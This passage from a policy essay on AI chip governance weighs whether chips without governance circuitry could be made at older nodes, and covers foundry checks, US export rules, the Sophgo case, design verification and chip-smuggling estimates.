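Sources disagree even on whether newer nodes make transistors cheaper. *Defying Moore* reports that the cost of a transistor halved between 12nm and 3nm. Tom's Hardware's *Chips aren't getting cheaper to make* reproduces a chart by Milind Shah of Google in which the cost has been flat or rising since 28nm. If Shah is right, buyers pay for newer nodes to get speed and lower power use, not cheaper transistors.

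Evidence on energy also favours a smaller gap. *Exstill* (2026), a proposal for a chip that generates text, compares energy measurements at 45nm with those at a later node. At the later node, the energy needed fell by a factor of 2.1 to 4.3 for arithmetic, 1.3 to 2.4 for reading a small block of on-chip memory, and less than two for sending a signal along a wire. Reaching external memory over a conventional connection took the same energy at both nodes. The improvement in external memory came from packaging that placed stacks of memory close to the processor.

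### What this means for 28nm

The omission argument relies on mask prices at 28nm and older, not at 12nm. Extending the model in *Defying Moore* to 28nm gives a much larger gap. In the worked example, the accelerator does about three times as much computing per square millimetre at 16nm as at 28nm. With the small further improvement from 16nm to 12nm, arithmetic would take about 3.5 times as long on a 28nm chip as on a 12nm one. If nothing else changed, the gap would grow from 2.9 to nearly eight.

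This estimate is rough because it combines figures from two different designs. It is close to the energy factor of 6.6, though the measurements in *Exstill* suggest that scaling tables exaggerate the savings. A reasonable range for the penalty of using 28nm instead of the leading edge is a factor of three to eight, assuming equally good designs and the same memory.

| Comparison | Gap | What the gap measures |
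|---|---|---|
| Trailing node (probably near 90nm) to leading node, Khan and Mann | about 33 | production and energy costs |
| Older nodes to 16nm and below, CSET | at least 10 | cost-effectiveness over three years |
| 40nm to 16nm, Khazraee and colleagues | 5.6 | TCO |
| 28nm to 16nm, Khazraee and colleagues | 2.5 | TCO |
| 12nm to 3nm, *Defying Moore* | 1.9–2.9 | speed of chips of equal size |
| 7nm to 3nm, *Defying Moore* | 1.2–1.45 | speed of chips of equal size |
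| 28nm to leading edge, estimated here | 3–8 | speed and energy combined |

Much of the apparent disagreement therefore comes from comparing different nodes. The estimates still conflict somewhat, since the 2.5 between 28nm and 16nm is nearly as large as the 2.9 across several later generations. That accelerator keeps its data on the chip, so it doesn't have to wait for external memory and benefits fully from better transistors.

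### New designs on old processes

A chip made on an old node can still use a newer design. The research group Epoch AI found that the H100, costing $34,000, does 17 times as much computation per dollar as the P100, costing $5,700. The H100 therefore does about 100 times as much computation per chip. Scaling factors from *Defying Moore* imply that better transistors account for a factor of roughly 13. Most of the remaining factor of eight comes from changes such as specialised matrix circuits and shorter number formats, which a designer could also use at 16nm.

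*Defying Moore* tested how far this could go by simulating a 12nm chip called Galileo, which has many small processor cores and on-chip memory that sends them data before they request it. Galileo needs smaller batches of data and less bandwidth than graphics processors, which reach high efficiency by working on large batches and use a lot of bandwidth moving values in and out of main memory.

| | Smaller Galileo vs 7nm A100 | Larger Galileo vs 5nm H100 |
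|---|---|---|
| Galileo's size | 498mm² | 830mm² |
| Galileo's power limit | 200 W | 350 W |
| Speed when running models | 2.5 times | 1.4 times |
| Speed in training | 2.2 times | 1.1 times |
| Power efficiency (running / training) | 7 / 6 times | 3.8 / 3 times |

The larger version was slower than the H100 at training BERT, the test closest to a modern language model. The article attributes the H100's result to its use of 8-bit numbers, which Galileo could also adopt.

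These results compare simulations of Galileo, which don't include manufacturing faults or immature software, with published or measured performance for finished Nvidia chips. More importantly, Galileo's design would also work at 5nm or 3nm, so a governed chip could have both the better architecture and the better transistors. OpenAI's 3nm chip is already a specialised design. If makers of both governed and ungoverned chips can use the same ideas, a 12nm variant is again two to five times slower.

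Other designs depend less on small transistors because they keep data close to the circuits that do the arithmetic. Groq, an American chip company, took this approach with a 14nm chip that stores a model's parameters in its own fast memory and has no external memory. Groq has sold access to these chips commercially. They can produce text very quickly, but each holds only about 230 megabytes, so a model with 70 billion parameters, stored at one byte each, would need more than 300 chips. Such a system can suit a company serving many customers with one model, but it is a poor fit for training, which needs much more memory.

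Stacked designs put the memory directly on top of the processor. *Breaking the Memory Wall for AI Chip with a New Dimension* (2020) describes Sunrise, a working chip that joined 40nm logic to memory made on a 38nm process. Its designers compared it with AI chips at 16nm, 12nm and 7nm and found that it had the best energy efficiency and the lowest cost for a given performance. But they estimated the other chips' manufacturing costs from die sizes, wafer prices and expected yields. Sunrise shows that stacking can make up for old transistors in at least one small chip, but it is weaker evidence about a large processor that trains models alongside thousands of others.

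A Chinese start-up is trying something similar at a more recent node. Live in the Future's *China 14nm AI chip matches 4nm cost math* reports that DFSX, which was founded in 2024 and has state funding, bonds 14nm processors to 18nm memory using direct copper connections. This would avoid the need for both advanced manufacturing and the stacked memory that SK Hynix and Samsung dominate. The performance figures are DFSX's own, and no independent benchmarks exist yet. If the figures hold up, 14nm will be a much stronger option for a country without access to advanced nodes, though the case for 28nm would improve less.

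Analogue in-memory chips go further by doing the arithmetic inside the memory. They store each parameter as an electrical property of a memory cell, such as its resistance, and the currents through many cells add up to the answer. Photonic chips do similar calculations with light. Neither method needs tiny transistors for the multiplication, but both need circuits to convert signals to and from digital form, and ordinary digital logic for the rest of the model. Efficient multiplication in a laboratory is therefore only weak evidence that a complete AI processor would be efficient. *Defying Moore* does not cover in-memory or analogue processing. If its estimates and the range of three to eight above turn out to be too pessimistic about old nodes, these methods are the most likely reason.

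### Mask prices in a large budget

The main adversary Petrie considers, the secret project with a billion dollars, aims to unlock existing chips, not make new ones, but its budget is still a useful yardstick for mask prices. A $40 million mask set at 3nm would take 4 per cent of that budget, and a $2 million set at 28nm would take 0.2 per cent. By choosing the older node, the project would save $38 million but get only between a third and an eighth as much computing for the rest of its money.

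The budget at which the newer node becomes the better choice is easy to calculate. Suppose each unit of computing costs k times as much at the old node, and the one-off costs are F<sub>old</sub> and F<sub>new</sub>. The two nodes provide equal amounts of computing when the budget is

B = (kF<sub>new</sub> − F<sub>old</sub>) / (k − 1).

If only mask costs are counted, B is $59 million when k is three and $45 million when k is eight. Any project with a budget above B should prefer the newer node. An organisation with less could hardly afford to develop a competitive AI chip at either node, so mask costs give few organisations a reason to choose the older one.

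Design costs separate them much better. The consultancy International Business Strategies, quoted by 雷锋网, put the cost of designing a chip at $62.9 million for 28nm and $476 million for 5nm. That difference is more than ten times the difference in mask prices. With these figures, B rises to $683 million if k is three and $535 million if k is eight. A $500 million project would get more computing from 28nm, because a 5nm design would leave it only $24 million for chips. For the billion-dollar project, 5nm would still provide 1.7 to 4.5 times as much computing as 28nm.

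These design costs are at the high end. The start-ups and narrow-accelerator projects discussed earlier spent far less at 7nm and 6nm, which would bring the threshold down to the low hundreds of millions of dollars or below. Stolen design files would lower it further. So for most projects large enough to worry a regulator, 28nm is the worse choice on cost alone, and they would use it only if no foundry would make them anything better.

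### Who would want one

The omission argument's third premise is that people want the variant. This is easy to believe if the variant is made at the same node as the governed chip, because it performs just as well and V only has to cover the cost of omission. Even a buyer who only slightly dislikes licensing might pay a few hundred dollars more per chip to avoid it.

At 28nm, avoiding the circuitry is not worth the extra cost for an ordinary company that can get a licence. If governed chips would cost it $100 million to own and run, the same computing at 28nm would cost $300 million to $800 million, plus NRE. Avoiding a licence check would therefore have to be worth at least $200 million. If the company's only worry is that a foreign government might switch its chips off, and it puts the chance at 10 per cent, it would have to expect a loss of more than $2 billion from the shutdown before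 even the cheapest 28nm variant made sense as insurance.

A shortage of advanced chips would improve the prospects of an older-node chip without the circuitry, because buyers who can't get advanced chips at any reasonable price may accept weaker ones. CNAS (2026) reported in May that chip manufacturing was becoming a binding constraint on the growth of AI computing, and would probably remain the limiting factor for at least a year. But a shortage would give buyers the same reason to accept an older-node chip with the circuitry.

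The premise is most plausible for a buyer who expects a regulator to refuse it a licence. That buyer can't have the governed chip, so t<sub>g</sub> doesn't affect its decision. The variant is worth buying if the computing is worth more to the buyer than the variant costs. In 2020, Khan and Mann wrote that training a leading AI model could take a month and cost $100 million. At three to eight times the cost, the same run would cost $300 million to $800 million, or it could take three to eight months on the original number of chips.

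A company competing at the frontier would fall behind under those conditions, which supports their conclusion that older chips are impractical for it. A government that wants one particular military or intelligence capability, and can wait a few months for it, might accept the same conditions. It could also use the chips to run a model that someone else has trained, which takes far less computing than training a new one.

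## Whether foundries would make it

A party with a design and a few million dollars for masks still needs a mask shop and a foundry that will accept the order. China still depends on foreign-owned suppliers for its 28nm and 40nm masks, so a government with authority over those suppliers could stop some orders before they reached a foundry. But Longtu Photomask plans to reduce that dependence, and large foundries often have their own mask shops. The foundry is the bigger obstacle, and how big depends on the process node.

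### The number of foundries at each node

| Node | Companies that make chips for others | Main locations | Owners |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advanced | TSMC, Samsung, Intel, SMIC | Taiwan, South Korea, United States, China | mostly private shareholders, but Chinese state bodies hold the largest stakes in SMIC and the US government owns about a tenth of Intel |
| Intermediate | the same four, GlobalFoundries and a few others | as above | as above, plus Abu Dhabi's state fund, which owns most of GlobalFoundries |
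| Mature | all of these, plus UMC, Hua Hong, Nexchip, Powerchip, Vanguard, Tower, X-FAB and others, with dozens of plants between them | as above, plus Japan, Singapore, Malaysia, Israel and Germany | a mixture of private and state owners |

The top row is even more concentrated than it looks. If Anyone Builds It, a website that accompanies a 2025 book calling for a halt to advanced AI, puts TSMC's share of the market for the most advanced logic chips at about 90 per cent. It says most AI chips come from versions of TSMC's 5nm process, which probably only two or three plants can run. TSMC also makes the newer AI chips, such as OpenAI's, that have moved to 3nm. SMIC, the largest Chinese foundry, makes 7nm chips without EUV machines, but in much smaller quantities.

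China's position is much stronger at older nodes. The Federation of American Scientists' *Taking on the World’s Factory* describes the country as trailing below 16nm but dominant at 28nm and above, which slightly overstates its position at the older nodes. Market estimates from late 2023 put China's share of the world's mature-node foundry capacity at roughly 30 per cent. That share was rising, and Chinese foundries have added a lot of capacity since, so it is probably above a third now.

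A check on orders gets weaker as the number of foundries grows, because a customer needs only one of them to accept. Suppose each foundry has a 95 per cent chance of recognising and refusing a forbidden order. The chance that all of them refuse is 86 per cent with three foundries and 21 per cent with 30. Even if each foundry were 99 per cent reliable, the chance that all 30 refuse would be only 74 per cent.

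This treats the foundries' refusals as independent. Foundries would stop more copiers if they told each other about rejected customers, since every failed attempt would make the next one riskier. But a copier will go to the laxest foundry, or to one whose government doesn't recognise the mandate, rather than choose at random, so the reliability of the others won't matter.

The order's size would not stand out either. A fleet of 100,000 chips as large as Nvidia's H100 takes about 1,700 wafers, before yield losses. If 28nm chips of that size do an eighth as much work, the same computing takes about 13,000 wafers. That is ten days of output for a large mature-node plant that processes 40,000 wafers a month.

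### Memory and packaging

AI processors usually need stacked memory called high-bandwidth memory (HBM). Two or three companies dominate its production, according to If Anyone Builds It. An H100 uses five stacks, so 100,000 similar chips would need half a million, and a new customer ordering that many would be hard to overlook. The United States has controlled exports of HBM since December 2024. The Chinese memory maker CXMT has been developing its own HBM, which would remove this obstacle for Chinese buyers.

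Packaging is less of a bottleneck. TSMC does much of the advanced packaging that joins AI processors to HBM, but Samsung, Intel, ASE and Amkor also offer it.

Some older-node designs avoid HBM, including Khazraee and colleagues' 28nm accelerator, Groq's 14nm chip and Sunrise, though Sunrise needs specialised bonding. Google's first TPU, at 28nm, used ordinary server memory. These designs can escape a check on HBM sales, but most of them need extra chips or have slower access to data. The HBM makers are therefore better able to stop a variant that would compete with a current AI processor than a weak one.

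### The check that already exists

The United States already requires foundries to check their customers, under *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025), a rule from the Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs export controls within the Commerce Department. Since 2022 the bureau had restricted sales to China of chips above certain performance limits, but foundries mostly had to rely on what customers told them about performance. In 2023 it added a warning sign for products with more than 50 billion transistors and high-bandwidth memory (HBM).

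The bureau found several ways for a dishonest customer to get around this. Chips with fewer than 50 billion transistors could exceed the performance limits. A customer could also order a chip just under the threshold and have a separate company package it into something more powerful. Foundries couldn't always check a chip's performance from the customer's design file, because doing so is difficult and contracts might forbid them to analyse the file.

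So the 2025 rule relies on two facts that are easier to verify. The foundry knows which node it is using, and it can confirm the transistor count with the packager. The rule presumes that any logic chip made at 16nm, 14nm or below is a restricted AI chip, and requires a licence to export it anywhere in the world. A foundry can overcome the presumption in these ways:

- The designer is on an approved list, which began with 33 companies, including Nvidia, Alphabet and Boeing.
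- The designer is "authorised". It must have its headquarters in Taiwan or a listed friendly country, have no parent in China or another country under a US arms embargo, and agree to let the foundry report on it.
- The foundry itself, or one of 24 approved packaging and testing companies, confirms that the finished package has fewer transistors than a set limit, which the original rule put at 30 billion.

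JD Supra's *BIS Issues Export Control Compliance Requirements for Semiconductor Fabricators* explains that approved and authorised designers still have to attest that their chips fall below the restricted level. For authorised designers, the foundry also fills in a vetting form and reports its sales every quarter. The form includes questions such as whether a freight company is the final destination and whether anyone seems to be paying too much. The bureau gave this work to foundries because only a few of them can make such chips, while there are far more of the designers and packagers they work with.

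The rule's legal status was unclear for more than a year. Its worldwide licence requirement first appeared in a separate regulation, the AI Diffusion Rule, which the Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce. A foundry could have argued that the check on customers had lapsed too. The bureau settled the matter with *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), in force since 19 November, which formally rescinds the AI Diffusion Rule but keeps the presumption. Designers that are neither approved nor authorised now have fewer ways to overcome the presumption, depending on where they or their parent companies are based, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access and Advanced* (2026), a client alert from the law firm Morrison Foerster.

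Authorised status is also due to become harder to keep. In April, the bureau's *Extension of Authorized Integrated Circuit (IC) Designer Status and Application Deadline* (2026) gave companies until 31 December 2026 to apply for the approved list. An applicant may count as authorised for 180 days after applying.

The rule has two gaps as a model for enforcing a governance mandate. The first is that it covers who the customer is and how powerful the chip is, but not what circuits the chip contains, so an Nvidia processor without governance circuitry would pass as easily as one with it. Lawmakers could close this gap by requiring the designer to attest to the circuitry as well. The second is that the presumption stops at 16nm. Extending it to 28nm would cover huge numbers of ordinary chips for cars, appliances and industrial machines, made by many more foundries. The present system is workable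 because the bureau deals with much smaller numbers.

### How Sophgo's order got through

The rule was a response to a failure of US export controls, which were meant to keep Huawei, the Chinese technology company, from using TSMC after 2020. In October 2024, researchers at the analysis firm TechInsights found that TSMC had made a key part of Huawei's Ascend 910B and 910C AI processors. The order had come from Sophgo, a Chinese chip design company. In a letter to the bureau in August, the House Select Committee on China (2026) valued the wafers at roughly $500 million and said that Huawei had obtained millions of dies (individual chips, before packaging) in 2023 and 2024. Sophgo has denied any business relationship with Huawei.

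The quantities are consistent. At the modelled price of $9,346 for a 7nm wafer given earlier, $500 million buys about 53,000 wafers. At 60 full-size chips per wafer, that is roughly 3.2 million chips before losses.

Sophgo needed no technical trick because it was a real design company ordering what appeared to be its own product, and TSMC had little reason to compare the order with anyone else's. TSMC had the layout, which it needs to make any chip, and it had made Huawei's earlier Ascend processors before the ban. An automatic comparison with its old files might therefore have flagged the order. Instead, an outside laboratory exposed it by taking apart a finished product, after Huawei already had the dies.

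The 2025 rule would have made this much harder. A company based in China can't be approved or authorised, so Sophgo would have needed either a US licence or a transistor count from a trusted packager. A front company in a friendly country, with hidden owners and a plausible product, would still have a chance. The vetting form and quarterly reports are meant to catch such a company, but they depend on documents that a patient fraudster can prepare.

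TSMC's incentives have changed as well. The committee's letter mentions a possible penalty of $1 billion. If TSMC made a 50 per cent profit on the order (an assumption), it earned $250 million, so a foundry that puts the chance of such a fine above one in four would expect to lose money on similar orders. Nothing in the letter suggests that TSMC knew where the dies were going, so the threat of a fine mainly gives it a reason to find out. According to the letter, it has cut ties with other companies over similar concerns. A small foundry with spare capacity and no American customers would have less to lose.

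### Checking the design and the finished chip

A governance mandate would need a check on the design as well as the customer. One option is approval before tape-out. The designer would give its source files and finished layout to a regulator or an accredited laboratory. Reviewers would confirm that the governance circuitry is present and connected, and would use software to check that the layout matches the source files. The regulator would then sign a digital fingerprint of the layout, a short code that changes if anyone alters the file. Mask shops and foundries would refuse any file without a valid signature.

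This avoids the confidentiality problem, because the foundry only has to compare fingerprints, not understand the design. But every respin would need a new approval, and anyone comparing the final masks with the reference would have to allow for the mask shop's optical corrections.

Someone then has to check that the factory made what the regulator approved. The most thorough method is to grind a finished chip down layer by layer, photograph each layer, reconstruct the circuit and compare it with the approved version. This destroys the chip, so inspectors can only do it to a sample. If a fraction f of the chips lacks the circuitry, a random sample of n will include at least one of them with probability

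1 − (1 − f)<sup>n</sup>.

To have a 95 per cent chance of finding a chip without the circuitry, inspectors would need to examine 29 chips if a tenth of the batch lacked it, and 299 if one in a hundred did. Because the same masks print a whole wafer, they could instead examine one chip from every wafer, which would find any ungoverned wafer in the batch and use up one chip in 60. But imaging tens of billions of transistors is too slow to do for every wafer, so inspectors would have to check most wafers with a quicker electrical test and image only a few.

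Regulators already require some finished chips to be tested. A January 2026 rule from the Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) allows certain AI chips to be exported to China only if, among other conditions, an independent laboratory in the United States has tested their performance. Checking circuitry is harder than checking performance, but chips would be sent to a laboratory in much the same way.

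Sampling can't detect chips that never enter the batch, so inspectors also need an account of how many wafers went in, how many chips came out and where they went. Much of this information may already exist. In *TSMC most definitely has a golden record of all AI chips*, Cankaya argues that TSMC keeps identity records for each AI chip, and describes a scheme in which every company in the supply chain signs the identity as it passes the chip on. The US Air Force's *MQA Report* describes a similar approach for defence chips, based on data from each step of design and production. The US Defense Department was trying this approach with a commercial foundry on a chip for GPS receivers.

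*Destructive Hardware Trojan Detection Protocol Brainstorming*, a forum post about registering a batch of chips and destroying a random sample of it, points out that once a chip is half dismantled, it may no longer be possible to prove which chip it was. A dishonest inspector could then make a false accusation that the manufacturer would find hard to answer.

Ilhan, Withers and colleagues (2026), in *Verifiable Semiconductor Manufacturing*, reviewed countermeasures from design to manufacture and concluded that none gives enough protection alone. They recommend several layers of checks, with the strictest reserved for the most critical chips. Neutral third parties would do the verification, and companies would share data in ways that protect their secrets. This approach seems right for leading AI processors, where a few designs account for most of the computing. It is less helpful at mature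 nodes, where a regulator would first have to pick out the AI chips from thousands of other designs.

### Inspecting factories under a treaty

A treaty could put inspectors inside the factories. If Anyone Builds It suggests monitoring HBM production, the fabrication of logic chips, packaging, testing and server assembly, along with key equipment such as EUV machines. It argues for this on the grounds that there are few suppliers and that current AI chips are easy to recognise by their large HBM capacity and specialised arithmetic circuits. A 28nm variant without HBM would lack one of those features and could come from an unmonitored factory.

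*Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (Barnett, Scher and Abecassis, 2025) rates how ready such measures are. It rates factory inspections, including checks that a plant makes only authorised designs, as "medium", meaning that real-world use would take significant effort. It rates verifying that new chips contain governance mechanisms built to specification as "low", meaning that no working prototypes exist.

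The easier of those two tasks matters more here. An ungoverned variant is an unauthorised design, so an inspector can object to it without knowing whether the governance circuitry on other chips works. The harder task is necessary for catching a chip whose circuitry is present but doesn't work.

Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, write that whistleblower programmes and interviews could test a country's claims about chip production. Making chips to an undeclared design involves mask-makers, process engineers, testers and packagers, any of whom might report it. They also acknowledge that remote location checks work only if the chips are made with the right mechanisms, so on-chip governance still needs someone to monitor the supply chain.

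*If Anyone Builds It* would ban the production of new AI chips altogether if monitoring turned out to be infeasible. Inspectors would no longer have to tell a governed chip from an ungoverned one, because either would be a violation. But the world would lose everything useful the chips could have done. All three proposals come from people connected with the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which favours a halt to advanced AI, so their agreement about feasibility isn't independent confirmation.

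### Added circuits and missing circuits

Most research on untrustworthy chipmaking is about a different problem, the hardware Trojan, which is a malicious change to a chip, usually a small extra circuit, that lets an attacker steal data or take control later. In *An Extensible Framework for Quantifying the Coverage of Defenses Against Untrusted Foundries*, Trippel, Shin and colleagues (2019) distinguished Trojans that add, replace or remove circuitry. They studied only additions and noted that researchers had left the other two largely unexplored.

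Their study covered more than 60 layouts of three designs, protected by methods that fill a chip's empty space or crowd its wiring so that a foundry has no room to add anything. Every method left gaps, often thousands of them. Even a method that left none wouldn't prevent an omission, because removing a circuit doesn't require empty space.

Finding a missing circuit should be easier than finding a Trojan. Someone looking for a Trojan doesn't know what it looks like or where it is, and it may stay inactive until it receives a rare combination of inputs. A required circuit has a known design and function, so an inspector can compare the chip with the reference or request an attestation from it. The check must also cover the circuit's connections, because a disconnected circuit does nothing.

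Omitting governance circuitry is harder to police than inserting a Trojan because the chip's owner may want the omission. The owner is the victim of a Trojan and will help to find it. Trippel and colleagues therefore trusted everyone except the foundry, including the designer and the people who test the finished chips. The designer of an ungoverned variant may have left the circuit out deliberately, and the owner may have paid extra for that. Only the regulator wants to find the omission, and it has none of the files unless the law provides them.

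### When the designer and the foundry work together

*Analyzing Collusion Threats in the Semiconductor Supply Chain* (Rekhi, Amberiadis et al., 2025), a paper from the US standards agency NIST, rates the threat from different combinations of dishonest parties on a scale from 0 to 10. For inserting a Trojan, the threat scores 10 if the designer, the manufacturer and the firm that integrates the design all collude. It falls to 8 without the manufacturer and to 6 without the designer. The designer is more dangerous than the manufacturer because it knows the chip well enough to hide something. The paper also calls testing a critical stage, because if it fails, bad chips reach the market unexamined.

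The scores only show a ranking, so an 8 isn't a third worse than a 6. They also rate added circuits, and the designer probably matters even more when circuitry is left out. The designer can omit it alone and send the foundry an ordinary-looking order, and an honest foundry would make the chips without noticing anything wrong. Design approval is meant to prevent that, and it works as long as the foundry refuses unsigned layouts.

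Layout approval would not prevent evasion if the foundry colluded with the designer. The designer can submit a layout that includes the governance circuitry, and the foundry can make the governed chip from it while making a variant without the circuitry from a second mask set that no regulator has seen. Evidence of the variant would then have to come from an independent mask shop, a mismatch in wafer counts, unexplained HBM purchases, a packaging company or an employee. A private designer and foundry would have to keep all of this hidden for as long as production lasted, and both would risk losing their other customers.

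A state that owns or controls both companies has far less to fear, because it can also instruct the mask shop and the packager, punish whistleblowers and keep inspectors out. SMIC and Huawei come closest to this now. Huawei designs AI processors, SMIC makes them, and a US mandate has no force in Chinese law, so they are free to leave governance circuitry out of every chip they make. However, the equipment and memory they can't buy limit the number and quality of the chips they can make. A treaty that China had joined would at least give inspectors a right to enter declared factories, and Barnett and colleagues see no technical obstacle to detecting the construction of new ones. A secret order inside an existing 28nm plant would be much harder to detect.

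### Who would find a foundry

The truth of the fourth premise, that some foundry will fabricate the variant, depends on the case. It is mostly false for a private copier that wants an advanced chip, provided that the United States, Taiwan and South Korea all back the mandate. The copier would have to deceive TSMC, Samsung or Intel, as Sophgo apparently deceived TSMC, because SMIC has little capacity to spare for outsiders. Deception could work again, but the copier would need a convincing company as well as a stolen design.

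Under current rules, a foundry would make whatever chip an established designer such as Nvidia or AMD sent it, including one without governance circuitry. The June text of the Chip Security Act places no duties on companies that only fabricate chips. Until a law requires design approval, only penalties on the designer can deter it from leaving the circuitry out.

At 28nm and older, almost anyone with a finished design could find a foundry. There are many to choose from, perhaps a third or more of the capacity is in China, and the US presumption doesn't apply. Refusals at these nodes would depend on each foundry's own caution, and a foundry would have little reason to be suspicious of a chip without HBM.

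## Whether it could be sold and used

A chip without governance circuitry works normally but can't give a valid attestation, so anyone who asks for one can refuse to buy the chip, install it or send it work. If nobody asks, the owner loses nothing. Enforcement therefore depends on who asks for attestations, how often they ask, and what happens when a chip can't provide a valid one.

### What a missing attestation reveals

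Many online games already work this way, according to CNAS's *Technology to Secure the AI Chip Supply Chain* (2024). They use a small security device called a trusted platform module to stop players from cheating. A computer without one can still run a word processor, but a game that checks for the module can block the player. Google runs a similar check on the chips in its own data centres to confirm that nobody has compromised them.

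A valid reply shows that the chip holds a registered key, but a designer could put a key in a chip that has no licensing circuit and register it anyway. To rule this out, someone other than the designer has to control the register, and should add a chip only after checking its design and testing samples.

Valid replies also can't show that a building contains no other chips. If a data centre returns 1,000 valid replies, a verifier knows that the data centre has access to 1,000 governed chips, but there could be another 1,000 chips in the next room. To rule that out, someone has to count the machines or measure the electricity they use. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes devices that could help, such as taps on the network between chips and sensors that record power use. These sit outside the chip, so they would work on a processor with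 no governance circuitry, provided inspectors can get into the building to install them.

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) cites an estimate that on-chip metering, once developed, would take another four years to become widespread enough. Until then, many legitimate older chips will also fail to attest, so an ungoverned variant could pass for one of them. A regulator could reduce this problem by registering the serial numbers of existing chips before the mandate starts.

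### A domestic firm selling at home

The regulator and the firm's customers would check the chips. A large cloud company that has to prove its own compliance would probably test every processor on delivery, because the test is automatic and costs almost nothing. At present they have nothing to check, and the June text of the Chip Security Act leaves out chips inside the United States, so an American firm that sells a chip without governance circuitry at home breaks no rule.

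If Congress passed a domestic mandate, it might copy the penalties for export violations. Under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, a civil fine can reach twice the value of the transaction, and wilful violators face up to 20 years in prison. CSIS's *Trump Administration Ratchets Up Export Control Penalties* reports that penalties are rising and that pending legislation could raise fines further.

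Smuggled chips can sell for 1.5 to 2 times the manufacturer's price, according to Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026), which gives some idea of what a seller of ungoverned chips could gain. If a buyer would pay $45,000 for an ungoverned version of a $30,000 processor, the seller gains $15,000 and risks a fine of $90,000, twice the sale price. The sale loses money on average if the chance of a fine is above one in six. If the buyer would pay $60,000, the gain is $30,000, the fine is $120,000, and the threshold is one in four.

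The cost of new masks hardly affects that calculation. Removing deeply integrated circuitry from a 5nm design would add the $600 per chip estimated earlier, which lowers the threshold from 16.7 to 16 per cent. An established designer's chance of being caught is surely much higher than either figure, because thousands of employees and customers would handle the chips and laboratories routinely take apart important new processors.

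A small company with few assets can't pay a fine of several billion dollars, so the threat of prison is the only deterrent left. But such a company would also have trouble paying for an advanced chip.

### A foreign firm selling into a regulated market

A customs officer can't see whether a processor contains a particular circuit, so the importer would have to vouch for the shipment, and the customer could test the chips on installation. The regulator may not be able to collect fines from a foreign maker, but it can act against the importer and the data centre, seize the chips, or ban the maker's products. A ban would cost a maker that earns much of its revenue in that market far more than it could save by leaving out the circuits.

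A cheap respin lets the maker sell chips with the governance circuitry to regulated customers and chips without it to buyers elsewhere. The mandate then covers only the chips in one country.

A company that can't install ungoverned chips at home could also rent time on them abroad, so a regulator would have to extend the mandate to rented computing and require foreign data centres to attest. American export rules have begun to cover the opposite case, in which foreigners rent controlled American chips. CyberScoop's *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (2026) reports a November rule that restricts sales to third-party data centres in countries under an arms embargo and requires licences for five more countries. Nvidia has said it is applying the new remote-access rules worldwide. A government that can regulate foreigners' use of its chips could probably regulate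 its own companies' use of foreign ones, since those companies are easier to reach.

### How many chips smugglers have moved

Export controls show how well penalties work when sellers and buyers both want to avoid detection. Tavenner's *Should We Track AI Chips?* cites an estimate that smugglers took more than 450,000 advanced AI chips into China in 2024 and 2025, enough for one or two of the largest AI supercomputers of early 2026. The article doesn't name the source, but Epoch AI's estimate is close. The table gives the main published estimates, with 90 per cent intervals in brackets. "H100 equivalents" adjusts for each chip's computing power.

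| Estimate | Chips, 2024 | Chips, 2024 and 2025 | H100 equivalents, 2024 and 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNAS | 136,000 (17,000–772,000) | | |
| ChinaTalk, a newsletter | uses the CNAS figure | 378,000 (191,000–1.01m) | 452,000 (194,000–1.3m) |
| Epoch AI | 169,000 (66,000–440,000) | 466,000 (211,000–1.09m) | 663,000 (294,000–1.59m) |

These estimates are less independent than they appear in the table. ChinaTalk started from the CNAS figure, and Epoch AI borrowed part of its method from CNAS.

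Epoch AI estimated the total in two ways. The first starts with the almost 300,000 H100 equivalents alleged in indictments or by journalists to have left legitimate supply chains, then adjusts for false allegations and undetected cases. The second multiplies the number of black-market sellers in China by the volume each one handles. The median estimates are about 530,000 and 700,000 H100 equivalents, respectively, which are reasonably close given how different the evidence is.

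The weakest input is the share of smuggling that gets detected. Epoch AI used a range of 10 to 80 per cent with a median of 25 per cent, influenced by detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud. The implied total is eight times larger at the bottom of that range than at the top. Many of the allegations also remain unproven in court. Even so, the lower end of the overall estimate is 290,000 H100 equivalents, so existing penalties have not stopped large-scale smuggling.

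*Covert Compute* (Kondi, 2026), a study for C4ADS, a non-profit that investigates illicit networks, traces likely routes using Chinese government records, trade data and company records. The routes include purchases by universities and shipments through South-East Asia. Feldgoise, who co-wrote CSET's 2026 study of location verification, told Tavenner that chips often pass through a server manufacturer, a distributor and a reseller before reaching the user, and each sale is a chance to divert them.

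Smuggling is also a much cheaper way to escape control than making a chip. CNAS found that a shell company typically costs a few thousand dollars and takes hours or days to set up, but can take investigators years to expose. In one case, a smuggler used a Malaysian shell company to order 2,400 AI chips, installed them in a local data centre to fool inspectors, and shipped them to China. Even a $2 million mask set costs hundreds of times as much as a shell company, before any chips are made. Smuggled processors, at 1.5 to 2 times the normal price, also look like a better buy than 28nm ones, which need three to eight times as much spending for the same work.

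That comparison would change under a mandate with operating licences, because a smuggled chip would stop working when its licence ran out. Demand for ungoverned variants should therefore grow if governance circuitry makes smuggling pointless.

### What location checks can find

The CSET study assessed five kinds of check: physical inspections, mail-in inspections, video inspections, inventory software, and geolocation by satellite, network or signal delay. According to Tavenner, a good method had to be verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable. Only physical inspections and signal-delay checks met all four criteria.

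The researchers then simulated more than 10 million scenarios to compare the cost of those two methods. Physical inspections never found more diverted chips per dollar than signal-delay checks. Assumptions shared by all the scenarios probably explain part of that consistency, but the direction makes sense because a server can query a chip every day and an inspector can't. The researchers still want physical inspections to follow up on suspicious results. They also see serious limits to signal-delay checks, and expect location verification to produce leads and raise smugglers' costs, but not to end smuggling.

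*Location Verification for AI Chips*, from the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, describes a software version as feasible soon and fairly cheap, and suggests combining it with a central chip registry. Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence already does part of this, and Nvidia says it will also keep checking customers' sites in person. Someone still has to act on the results, and the resources of the Bureau of Industry and Security are extremely constrained, according to Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*.

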